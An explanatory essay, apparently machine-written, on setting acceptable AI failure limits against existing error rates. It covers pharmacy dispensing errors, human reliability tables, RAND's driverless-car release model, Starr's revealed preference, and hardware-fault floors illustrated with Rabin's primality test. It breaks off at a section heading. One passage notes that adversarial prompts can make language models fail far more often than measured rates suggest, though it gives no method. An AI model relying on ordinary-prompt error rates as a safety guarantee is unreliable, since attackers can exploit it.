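# Setting acceptable AI failure rates by the error rates of existing systems

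## What it means to tie an AI failure limit to existing error rates

A failure limit is the highest error rate that a regulator, buyer or operator will accept from a system. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes over work that people or older machines do now, one way to set the limit is to find out how often they fail and hold the AI system to that rate or some fraction of it. Regulators of aircraft, reactors, railways, cars and medical devices have used such benchmarks. Much of the difficulty is deciding which existing errors to count, and in what unit.

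Before a pharmacy gives a patient a filled bottle, for example, a pharmacist checks that the pills match the drug on the prescription. In the randomised trial *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, each participant made 200 such checks, half of them with an AI aid that compared the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line with a reference image. Dispensing errors at this stage can exceed 1%, according to *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, while recent image-recognition models are more than 98% accurate. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a model of this kind to do the check alone and must decide how many wrong bottles it may let through. The chain can't directly compare the model's error rate of under 2% with the pharmacy's 1%, because the first is a share of images misjudged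 and the second is a share of prescriptions wrongly filled.

### Failure probability, exposure and severity

*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines a failure as any deviation from expected performance and leaves the specifics to each field. In the bottle check, a failure could be passing a wrong bottle or holding back a right one. The failure probability, p, is the chance of a failure on one occasion. Exposure is the amount of activity over which failures are counted, such as a number of bottles, hours or miles. Severity is the harm a failure causes. Over n occasions, the expected number of failures is p × n, and the expected harm is that number multiplied by the average severity.

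*Impact of Dispensing Services in an Independent Community Pharmacy* cites Flynn and colleagues, who found four errors a day in American pharmacies that filled about 250 prescriptions a day, an error rate of 1.6% per prescription. Only 6.5% of the errors were clinically significant, so the rate of significant errors was about 0.1%. A pharmacy with these rates would fail a 1% limit that covered all errors but pass one that covered only clinically significant errors.

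To convert the rate into other units, one needs extra facts. Assume that the pharmacy opens for ten hours a day and that a typical patient collects twelve prescriptions a year. Then:

- per task, the rate is 0.016 errors per prescription;
- per hour, it is 25 prescriptions × 0.016 = 0.4 errors;
- per person-year, it is 12 prescriptions × 0.016 = 0.19 errors, or roughly one every five years for each patient.

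These figures describe one pharmacy. If an AI service checked bottles for a hundred such pharmacies at the same 1.6% error rate, it would make 40 errors an hour, a hundred times as many as the single pharmacy, though no patient would be any worse off. A limit on errors per hour would penalise the service for its volume.

Mismatched units can distort a comparison of error rates even within one field. *The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* reports errors in 2% of hospital discharge prescriptions but only 0.2% of individual drug orders, because one prescription lists many drugs. An earlier study in North-West England found at least one error in 34.5% of the discharge prescriptions that doctors wrote. That is about 17 times the pharmacists' rate per prescription, but it would look about 170 times higher if compared with their rate per drug order.

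Some conversions of a measured error rate into another unit rest on a guess. The essay *Humans are very reliable agents* starts from roughly one death per 100 million miles of American driving, assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, and arrives at one fatal failure in 10 billion decisions. Assuming ten decisions per mile would have given one in a billion. One reader objected that most wrong decisions at the wheel are not fatal, because the driver corrects them with the next decision. Deaths per mile are measured, but the rate per decision depends mostly on an assumption about what counts as a decision, and anyone who holds an AI system to that rate should state the assumption.

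### Relative and absolute targets

The background error rate is how often failures already occur, per task, hour or person, before the new system arrives. The incumbent is the person, machine or process that does the task now and that the AI system would replace or join. A relative target defines the failure limit by comparison with the background rate:

p(AI) ≤ k × p

Here k is the margin factor. At k = 1 the rule is parity, meaning the new system may fail no more often than the existing one. At k = 0.1 it may fail at most a tenth as often. The rule is meaningful only if both probabilities use the same unit and the same definition of failure.

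*Impact of Dispensing Services* also reports four dispensing errors for every 10,000 items in community pharmacies in England and Wales, and the worked example uses this rate. To show the scale, the last column applies each limit to the 4.1 billion prescriptions that American pharmacies dispensed in 2017.

| Margin factor k | Highest allowed p(AI) | Equivalent to | Errors in 4.1 billion prescriptions |
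|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 1 in 2,500 | 1,640,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.00004 | 1 in 25,000 | 164,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000004 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1,640 |

An absolute target is a number that does not depend on how any existing system performs, such as "no more than one wrong bottle in a million". Against the English and Welsh baseline, that equals k = 0.0025. A relative target changes with the baseline. If a regulator used the American 1.6% instead, parity would allow forty times as many errors, and even a tenfold improvement on it (0.16%) would allow four times as many as parity in England and Wales. Some of the gap between the two countries may come from how each study looked for errors, but a regulator would still have to choose a baseline.

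Regulation and medicine use three related terms. A reference system is an existing system, accepted as safe enough, that a regulator compares a new one against. Marginal risk is the risk that a new system adds to a stated baseline. Non-inferiority is a statistical finding that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Unlike strict parity, this standard can allow the new method to be slightly worse.

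### Hardware faults, operator errors and process failures

"The existing error rate" can refer to at least three things: the rate of hardware faults, operator errors, or failures of the whole process. In a pharmacy, a hardware fault is a server or scanner breaking down, an operator error is a technician taking the wrong box from the shelf, and a process failure is the wrong medicine reaching a patient after everyone has had a chance to stop it. Hardware generally fails far less often than people do, though measured fault rates vary with the component. The failure rate of the underlying machine also sets a hardware floor, below which making the software more reliable barely changes the total failure rate.

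Operator error and process failure are easy to confuse because both involve people. The English and Welsh study counted 22 near misses for every 10,000 items alongside the four dispensing errors. If a near miss is a slip that staff caught in time, then staff made at least 26 slips and caught 22 of them. In symbols,

p(process failure) = p(slip) × p(checks miss it, given a slip) = 0.0026 × 0.15 ≈ 0.0004

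This sum leaves out slips that nobody noticed, so the true rates are probably higher. It still separates three numbers that a careless reader could each call "the pharmacy's error rate": 0.26% for slips, 15% for the share of slips that the checks miss, and 0.04% for the whole process.

Which of these rates applies depends on what the AI system replaces. If it replaces only the check, it should be compared with the 15% of wrong bottles that human checks miss. A model that missed 2% of wrong bottles would let through about half a bottle per 10,000 items, where the human checks let through four. If it also misjudged 2% of right bottles, it would hold back about 200 of them, a much milder failure but one that somebody must deal with. If instead a machine fills the bottles and no one checks them, it should be compared with the 0.04% of items that are still wrong after human checks. A regulator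 who allowed that machine the human slip rate, reasoning that people make slips too, would multiply the wrong medicines reaching patients by 6.5.

The existing process may include people other than staff. Patients detected half of the 19,550 errors covered by *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020*, and pharmacy personnel detected 30%. Counting errors at the counter will give a higher rate than counting medicines wrongly taken. The existing process may also include software. At a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs, pharmacists rechecked prescriptions that review software had approved. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* reports that they judged 0.24% improper in one group and 1% in another, where pharmacists worked under a new scheme. An AI system introduced there would join a mixed process, so neither the software's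 record nor the pharmacists' could serve alone as its baseline.

A very low recorded error rate also deserves scrutiny, because it may count only the errors that were caught. *Implementation and evaluation of whole-course-based Internet Hospital Outpatient Pharmacy Services* reports an error rate of 0.0011% for prescription review, or six errors in 552,121 prescriptions. A second check at dispensing found those six, so the rate excludes any errors that passed both checks.

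### How analysts estimate human error

For many tasks, no one has counted human errors. Human reliability analysis, a branch of engineering that developed around weapons and nuclear plants, tries to estimate them. Its best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) described it in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

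The analyst first breaks a job into small steps, such as reading a meter or closing a valve. The handbook's tables give a nominal human error probability for each step, which is the chance of getting it wrong in ordinary conditions. The analyst adjusts this probability for stress and experience, and then for dependence, meaning that failure on one step can make failure on the next more likely. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each chain of events that ends in failure and adds the results to get the probability of failure for the whole job. Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft (2022), in *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, used a related method, with focus groups and observation, to divide dispensing into steps and look for the errors likely at each one.

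Swain and Guttmann attach an uncertainty range to almost every figure:

| Error | Estimated probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Not responding to a single alarm light | 0.0001 | 0.00005 to 0.001 |
| Misreading a digital display | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Misreading an analogue meter | 0.003 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Mistake in simple arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| Checker with a written list misses another person's error | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
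| Error under extreme stress | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.75 |

Human error rates can depend more on working conditions than on the task. When more than 40 alarms sound together, the estimated chance of failing to respond to a given one rises from 0.0001 to 0.25. Moderately high stress doubles an experienced worker's error rate on a step-by-step task and multiplies it by five on a task that keeps changing. For a novice, the multipliers are four on the step-by-step task and ten on the changing one.

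SPAR-H, a simplified descendant of THERP, has a separate multiplier for time pressure. Kelly and Boring (2009) taught the method to the Commission's staff in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, using the example of a crew trying to restore a plant's failed service water. The nominal failure rate for an action is 0.001. Having barely enough time multiplies it by 10, high stress by 2 and high complexity by 5, giving 0.1, or one failure in ten attempts. Kelly and Boring put ordinary human performance between one error in 100 and one in 1,000, and exceptionally good performance between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. They also warn that regulators are tempted to assume lower error rates than people can achieve.

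Dependence between checkers limits how many errors an extra check catches. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and work independently, together they miss 1%. Swain and Guttmann tell the analyst to assume high dependence between people who check the same work in turn. Under their formula, the second checker misses (1 + 0.10)/2 = 55% of the errors the first missed, so together they miss 5.5%. They don't count any further reduction from a third checker. Machines have a more severe form of this problem, called common-cause failure, where one fault makes many copies or components fail together.

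Swain and Guttmann call most of these numbers derived data, some extrapolated from loosely related measurements and some based on their own judgment, and tell users not to expect precision. But when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later compared predictions from another simplified version of THERP with reactor operators' results in requalification examinations, the average prediction was off by only about a factor of two, with little or no bias among the small probabilities and considerable bias among the larger ones. An error of that size matters little for ranking a plant's weak points, which is much of what the handbook was for, but it matters more for setting a legal limit. The range for a checker's misses runs from 0.05 to 0.5, so requiring an AI to do ten times better than the top of the range sets the same limit as requiring it to match the bottom.

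### Three positions on the limit

One position is that an AI system should fail no more often than the existing system, because rejecting an AI that fails less often leaves people with the system that fails more. Another is that developers should improve reliability until they reach the floor set by hardware failures and then stop, since further software work would hardly change how often the whole system fails. A third is that the limit should be stricter than the existing system's failure rate or independent of it, either as a fixed number or as a duty to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

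## The case for requiring AI only to match or beat what it replaces

When a regulator turns down an AI system, people or older machines carry on doing the work and making their usual errors. The argument for parity counts those errors as a cost of the refusal:

1. Someone will do the task whether or not an AI system does it.
2. The incumbent causes a known amount of harm.
3. An AI system that causes less harm per task would reduce the total.
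4. Refusing the AI system therefore costs the lives it would have saved.

If the task comes up N times a year either way, and h is the average harm each time, the yearly cost of refusal is

N × (h(incumbent) − h(AI))

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, according to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). A system that did all the driving and killed 10% fewer people per mile would have saved about 3,700 lives. It would also have killed about 33,300 people, so the argument for allowing it can be hard to accept even if it is right.

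The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin studied crash data from Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. In Connecticut Public's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin compared the daily death toll on American roads to losing a plane carrying more than 100 people, and Waymo's results to those of a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) calls this position compelling but asks for stronger evidence. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, offers a rival analogy, that people die of cancer while a new drug is on trial and that this doesn't justify dropping the trial. Both analogies are compatible with the four steps, and the two sides disagree only about whether anyone knows h(AI) well enough yet.

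### Testing the premises

Step 1 doesn't specify who the "someone" is. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) asks whether developers should compare a model with the average human or the best one. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans*, choose the best human who was reasonably available, which often means whoever the system replaced. Suppose a hospital's top radiologist misses 2% of tumours, the night-shift doctor misses 6% and an AI system misses 4%. The system would help patients if it replaced the night-shift doctor but harm them if it replaced the top radiologist. Comparing it with the average doctor could hide that difference.

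Some of what an AI system does may also be new activity. A passenger in a driverless taxi might otherwise have driven, but might also have taken a train or stayed at home. In the last case there was no crash risk to remove, so any crash the taxi has is an addition. Suppose automated cars do all the driving at r times the human death rate per mile, and total mileage grows by a fraction g. Deaths fall only if

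r × (1 + g) < 1

Cars that are 10% safer per mile (r = 0.9) lose their whole advantage once mileage grows by about 11%, while cars that are 90% safer lose it only when people travel ten times as far. Litman's *A New Traffic Safety Paradigm* (2025) treats total vehicle travel as a risk factor in its own right. The extra trips may still be worth their risk, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that people already accept danger to travel. But only the benefits of those trips can justify them, because they don't replace anything more dangerous.

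Step 2 is well supported where governments already count the harm, as they do with road deaths. It is weaker for dispensing errors, because the American rate and the English and Welsh rate differ fortyfold. Existing systems can also improve. If ordinary cars get safer over the next thirty years, a comparison with today's drivers will overstate how much harm automation prevents.

Step 3 holds only if the AI system's measured failure rate lasts in real use and its failures are about as harmful as the ones they replace. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of evidence a buyer might accept. In one case study, an AI system replaced one of the two humans who evaluated tenders. The human-AI pair gave inconsistent results 2.8% of the time, below a preset limit of 5%, with 95% confidence. The study concluded that the new process was no worse than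 the old one and that the AI system could partly replace human reviewers. However, two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so a low rate of inconsistency doesn't establish a low rate of bad decisions.

The same reasoning can justify a system that fails more often than people do. Mainz and colleagues argue that a hospital may sometimes be right to use an AI system that is less accurate than its doctors. A cheaper system frees money that could save more lives elsewhere, and a faster one might catch a deadly disease while doctors can still treat it. They cite a review of musculoskeletal radiology in which AI did worse than clinicians in only 3.8% of studies, and then by about 5% on average. They also recognise that many moral philosophers would call it wrong for a hospital to miss a few more stomach cancers so that it can treat more broken ankles, even if this produced more health overall.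 Anyone who defends parity purely because it reduces total harm needs to explain why the limit should be k = 1 and not something looser.

### RAND's early-release model

Step 4 treats a refusal as permanent, but a regulator can tell developers to come back with something better. Whether that costs lives depends on how long they take. RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, tries to put numbers on the delay for driverless cars. It compares three policies for allowing sales to consumers, which Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) lists by their names in the report:

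- Improve10 allows sales when the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver (k = 0.9).
- Improve75 waits until they are 75% safer (k = 0.25).
- Improve90 waits until they are 90% safer (k = 0.1).

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the model behind the comparison. The user chooses how fast travel grows, how fast ordinary cars get safer, how quickly people adopt automated cars, how much extra travel those cars cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model then calculates the deaths each year with and without automated cars. It doesn't predict which inputs will prove correct.

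Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios comparing Improve10, a policy that allows self-driving cars once they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, with policies that wait for safer cars. Over about 15 years, Improve10 saved more lives than the stricter policies in nearly all scenarios. Over about 30 years, waiting never led to fewer deaths. The difference ranged from almost none to more than half a million additional deaths.

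RAND illustrates the result with two futures. In one, consumers can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven in America after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other future, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers trust them more, and the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

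A simplified version of the sum shows where those lives come from. It assumes that deaths without automation stay at 37,000 a year, that adoption and improvement rise linearly, and that adoption stops rising at 80% of miles. The last two rows of the table are extra cases that test the assumptions.

| Year of release | Safety compared with human drivers | Years to reach 80% of miles | Lives saved by 2070, simplified sum | RAND's figure |
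|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10% better, rising to 90% by 2035 | 40 | 780,000 | 1.1 million |
| 2040 | 90% better | 30 | 400,000 | 580,000 |
| 2020 | 10% better and never improves | 40 | 90,000 | |
| 2025 | 90% better | 30 | 800,000 | |

The simplified totals are lower than RAND's, partly because they leave out growth in travel, but the ratio between the two futures is almost the same. The initial 10% advantage contributes little. In the third row, where the early cars never improve, waiting until 2040 for much better ones saves over four times as many lives. In the fourth row, developers need only five extra years to reach 90%, and waiting causes no extra deaths. RAND's result therefore depends on the cars improving a lot after release, and on developers being unable to make the same improvement quickly without releasing them.

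Kalra and Groves expected this because driverless cars learn from the situations they meet, and the small test fleets of 2017 gathered miles slowly. In Mozes (2017), *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, Groves says that nearly perfect cars may be extremely difficult to achieve without widespread deployment. The report calls fast improvement without wide use implausible. RAND's 2016 article went further, suggesting that even cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives overall if early release made them improve fast enough.

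Others doubted the assumptions at the time. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association told Mozes that the analysis was "deeply speculative", because nobody had agreed how to measure the cars' safety or compare it with human drivers'. *Rand's AV Study* (2017), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, questioned the assumptions that learning would be slow and adoption would take decades. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles and had worked on Google's driverless car project. It said neither the spouse nor the companies had influenced the research.

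Kalra and Groves worried about a public backlash. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves warns that early deaths could put the technology "on ice for 20 years". RAND's strict scenario has a delay of the same length, so a release that provoked such a backlash could lose most of its intended benefit. Partly for this reason, the report suggests that a standard between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect" may save the most lives.

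No one sold consumers the driverless cars RAND imagined in 2020, and regulators didn't keep such cars off the roads until 2040 either. Waymo had opened its taxi service to the public in ten American cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports Slotkin's finding that over nearly 100 million miles, Waymo's cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers on the same roads. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so Waymo achieved this with a tiny share of the country's traffic. Fast improvement without mass adoption therefore looks much more plausible than it did in 2017. But Waymo's cars were carrying passengers while they improved, so their record doesn't support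 keeping driverless cars off public roads. A limited release in a few cities seems to have provided much of the learning that Kalra and Groves expected to require wide consumer sales.

### Starr and the risks that society already accepts

RAND's argument depends on a forecast, whereas Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, relied on the historical record. In a 1969 paper, he proposed a method, known as revealed preference, that uses the risks a society has long tolerated to infer how much risk it will accept in exchange for a benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote the method's two assumptions: that accident records show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind them last long enough to guide later decisions.

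Starr compared miners' wages with their accident rates, then estimated the death risk and the value of several everyday activities. Three findings followed:

- The public seems willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
- People seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks.
- Acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable.

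If Starr was right, the death rate on the roads is evidence of how much risk the public will accept from a machine that does the same job. But the argument supports parity only when the new risk is of the same kind as the old one. An amateur pilot chooses the risk of flying a small plane. If AI-flown delivery aircraft had the same death rate but killed people in the houses below, who did not choose that risk, Starr's ratio would imply a margin factor of about k = 0.001.

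Starr also did not treat tolerated risk as the right target for a new technology. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) cites the range he recommended for nuclear power, from an upper bound of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the accepted risks of everyday life, down to a design target of one per 100 million. The American road toll in 2016 was about one death per 9,000 people, so AI drivers that only matched that rate would have slightly exceeded Starr's upper bound. Starr's figures are also shaky. When Otway and Cohen refitted his data, they found that risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and the sixth power for involuntary ones, and they called the ratio of 1,000 speculative.

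### One standard for people and machines

A limit that applies only to machines can keep the worse performer in the job. In the pharmacy example, human checkers missed an estimated 15% of wrong bottles. Suppose a regulator lets an AI checker miss no more than 1%. A model that misses 2% would fail, and the humans would keep the job without having to pass any test.

Hardoon (2026), a former chief data officer of Singapore's monetary authority, objects to this kind of asymmetry in *The 'human exception' in AI governance*. In call centres, Hardoon notes, companies demand full transcripts, constant monitoring and an off switch for AI voice agents, while supervisors only occasionally sample the calls of human agents doing the same work. Miessler (2025), in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans*, responds to the complaint that AI gives different answers to the same question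 by arguing that a hundred security experts assessing the same system would also differ, as would one expert asked ten times over a few months. RAND's researchers made a similar comparison with new human drivers, who are allowed on the road after meeting a fairly low standard.

Consistency alone doesn't lead to parity, though. Hardoon would measure people as strictly as machines, including monitoring them for fatigue and auditing them for bias, which could mean a strict limit for both. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, agrees that people get more lenient treatment, and notes that a Florida driver who kills someone while drunk can eventually drive again. But Masley wants to keep the higher standard for computers, because engineers can monitor and reprogram them in ways that would be monstrous to impose on a person. If machines are easier to fix, asking more of them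 is not obviously unfair. By the counterfactual argument, it becomes a mistake when the stricter limit keeps out a better system and leaves a worse one in place.

### Raising the baseline

If developers only have to match people, they may have little reason to improve after that. One answer is to raise the baseline as systems get better. European transport regulation already has a rule that can work this way, known by its French initials as GAMAB. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it as requiring that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Once an AI system becomes the state of the art, its successor has to match it. If each new system must also have a failure rate at least 10% lower than the last, the rate falls by at least about 65% over ten generations.

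For this to work, the rule has to refer to whatever does the task now. A limit written as "no worse than the average human driver" would stay near the human rate even after machines had taken over most driving. If the limit were instead tied to the best system anywhere, a car that beats human drivers but falls short of the best driverless taxi would fail even in a town where no such taxi operates, and people there would go on driving themselves. On the counterfactual argument, the right baseline for that town is its human drivers until it has something better.

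The regulator must also decide what to do about AI systems already in use. If developers can upgrade self-driving cars through software, the whole fleet can meet a new limit. If they can't, the older cars keep failing at their old rate until their owners replace them or the regulator takes them off the road. Removing them would save lives only if their passengers switched to something safer, and some might go back to driving themselves.

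## The case for treating hardware faults as the point where more reliability stops mattering

A developer could aim for the hardware floor, the failure rate of the machine that runs the software, instead of the incumbent's error rate. The clearest example comes from a test for prime numbers, because mathematicians can prove how often the test itself goes wrong.

### Rabin's primality test

Cryptographic systems need very large prime numbers, and dividing a candidate by every possible factor would take far too long. Michael Rabin's *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality* (1980) describes a faster test. To test a number n, the computer picks a random number b smaller than n and runs a short calculation on the pair. For some values of b, which Rabin called witnesses, the result proves that n is composite, or not prime. If b isn't a witness, the computer picks another. After k tries without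 a witness, it declares n prime.

Rabin proved that when n is composite, at least three quarters of the numbers his primality test can choose for a check will reveal that it is composite. One check with a randomly chosen number therefore misses a composite with probability below 1/4, and k independent checks all miss it with probability below 4^-k. The test never rejects a prime. With 30 checks, the bound is less than 10^-18, or "one expected error in a billion billion tests". Rabin remarked that this seemed small compared with the frequency of machine errors.

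Harold Abelson and Gerald Jay Sussman made a similar remark about the Fermat test, a simpler method with a known flaw, in a footnote to their programming textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass the test whatever random choices the computer makes. Only 255 of them are below 100 million. Abelson and Sussman wrote that for a very large number chosen at random, the chance of hitting one is smaller than the chance that cosmic radiation will cause an error when the computer runs a correct algorithm. They added that anyone who rejects the algorithm for the first reason but not the second is thinking as a mathematician and not as an engineer.

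### Calculating the floor

These remarks don't quantify machine errors, but Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) did in *Too good to be true*. The simple primality test they examined returns 1 or 0, and the machine instructions for the two answers differ by a single bit. If that bit flips in memory, the program accepts every odd number as prime. They assumed that Rabin's test also contains at least one such bit.

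Judging by Google's records, a memory module has about an 8% chance of an error in any year. For a four-gigabyte module, that is about 10^-19 per bit per second. If the program stays in memory for a month between restarts, the chance that the critical bit flips in that time is f = 2.6 × 10^-13.

A composite number can now get through in two ways. Either the bit has flipped, with probability f, or it hasn't and all k checks miss. Adding the two gives

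p = 4^-k × (1 − f) + f ≥ f

However many checks the computer runs, p can't fall below f.

| Checks (k) | Bound on the algorithm's own error, 4^-k | Total, including the memory fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 × 10^-7 | 9.5 × 10^-7 |
| 20 | 9.1 × 10^-13 | 1.2 × 10^-12 |
| 21 | 2.3 × 10^-13 | 4.9 × 10^-13 |
| 25 | 8.9 × 10^-16 | 2.6 × 10^-13 |
| 30 | 8.7 × 10^-19 | 2.6 × 10^-13 |
| 64 | 2.9 × 10^-39 | 2.6 × 10^-13 |

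At 21 checks the two terms are about equal. Going from 21 to 30 makes the algorithm about 260,000 times more reliable but cuts the total error probability by less than half. Cryptographers often ask for an error probability of 2^-128, which in theory takes 64 checks, but on this computer the actual probability would be more than 2^80 times higher.

Better memory lowers the floor. A parity bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, so a single flip is detected and an undetected error requires two. If λ is the flip rate per second and the computer checks parity every R seconds, the rate of undetected errors falls from λ to λ²R. With a parity check every tenth of a second, f for the month drops to about 2.6 × 10^-33, and extra software checks remain worthwhile until about k = 54. Error-correcting memory that can detect two flips reduces the rate to λ³R², which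 puts the floor far below 2^-128. If a developer had stopped at 21 software checks because of the old memory, the software would then be much less reliable than the hardware.

### How often chips corrupt data

Gunn and colleagues modelled random bit flips in memory. Data centres also contain chips whose small defects sometimes cause wrong calculations without warning, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that error-correcting memory protects stored data but can't catch a mistake made during a calculation.

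Several teams have measured the problem in different ways. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) counted defective chips across Google's data centres, then checked how often known bad ones gave wrong outputs. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored language model training on graphics processing units (GPUs) at ByteDance. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, took 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and reran the jobs that had exposed them. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, ran identical calculations on healthy and defective machines and compared the results.

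| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mitra and colleagues | Chips that silently corrupt data | About 1,000 per million |
| Mitra and colleagues | Wrong outputs from known defective chips | Median of one per 1,200 hours of checking for ordinary processors, one per 1,100 for AI chips |
| Lei and colleagues | Confirmed incidents during training | 18 in 35 million GPU-hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | Share of reruns that gave a wrong result, for each defective GPU | From 100% down to one in 100 million |
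| Ma and colleagues | Share of wrong values in parts of the model's calculations, for each defective machine | From none to 2.9% |

Meta (2025) also reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that engineers used to worry about. But this per-device rate can't be used as f for a single calculation, because most chips don't have such a defect and a few fail repeatedly.

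The ByteDance training record comes closest to a usable rate, at one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Meta's Llama 3 training gives a similar figure. Altenbernd and colleagues cite six incidents in 54 days, which on about 16,000 GPUs is one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports a mean of 4,114 hours between errors for Nvidia's H100 chips, but that figure covers errors the hardware flagged, so it doesn't measure silent corruption.

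The true rates are probably higher, since engineers can count only the faults they find. Zheng and colleagues report that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs. Software can look for impossible results, such as infinite values, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 1% of the values corrupted by simulated circuit faults were of this kind.

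An AI model also depends on more than hardware. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced the causes of 92 incidents with three common symptoms in large training jobs. Infrastructure, which includes some software as well as chips and storage, caused 45, and engineers' own code caused 47. If f stands for every failure that a better model would not prevent, it should include bugs like these, many of which a developer can fix.

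### Four conditions for the argument

Rabin's 4^-k bound is a theorem about every composite number, but no comparable theorem limits how often a language model gives a wrong answer. Developers estimate that rate from test questions, and the estimate covers only questions like those. Testing alone would take about 12 trillion questions without a single mistake to show that a model's error rate was below 2.6 × 10^-13.

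Each of Rabin's checks uses a fresh random number, so the errors are independent and the chance that every check misses is the product of the individual chances. Asking a language model the same question 21 times doesn't give this independence, because the model can repeat the same misunderstanding. Gunn and colleagues illustrate the danger with police line-ups, supposing that 1% are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. On their figures, guilt is about 94% likely if three witnesses all pick the suspect, but only about 59% likely if ten do, because that much agreement suggests the line-up was badly run. Ten identical answers from a model might likewise reflect one shared fault.

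Hardware faults often violate this condition too. A flipped bit in the primality program stays flipped until someone restarts the computer, and every incident that Lei and colleagues detected came from a lasting fault that recurred on the same device. Repeating a calculation on the same chip is therefore a weaker check than repeating it on a different chip.

When Rabin's test fails, a composite number passes as prime, whether the algorithm or the memory is to blame. Because the result is the same, it makes sense to add the two probabilities and care only about the total. In an AI system, the two kinds of failure can do very different amounts of harm. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped individual bits while training small language models and found that many flips had no noticeable effect, while others filled the calculation with invalid numbers. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues,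 2026) simulated lasting hardware faults in 7,664 training runs. The models withstood infrequent faults, but faults in some critical circuits ruined training even at moderate rates.

A language model's mistakes are often fluent and plausible, so a user may act on them. If an average model error did 1,000 times as much harm as an average hardware fault, the model's error rate would have to fall to a thousandth of the hardware fault rate f before the two did equal total harm. Some hardware faults are also serious. Meta warns that corrupted outputs can get past a system's privacy rules.

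**The argument assumes that no adversary can exploit the errors.** The Fermat test is reliable for random numbers, but anyone can submit 561, the smallest Carmichael number, and it will pass every time. Rabin's test resists this because an attacker can choose the number n but can't predict the random base b. Language models are closer to the Fermat test. People write prompts designed to make them fail, and an error rate measured on ordinary prompts doesn't limit how often those adversarial prompts succeed. An attacker may even be able to raise the hardware fault rate f, since Gunn and colleagues note that a user can disturb protected memory by writing to neighbouring cells.

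### How far AI models are from the floor

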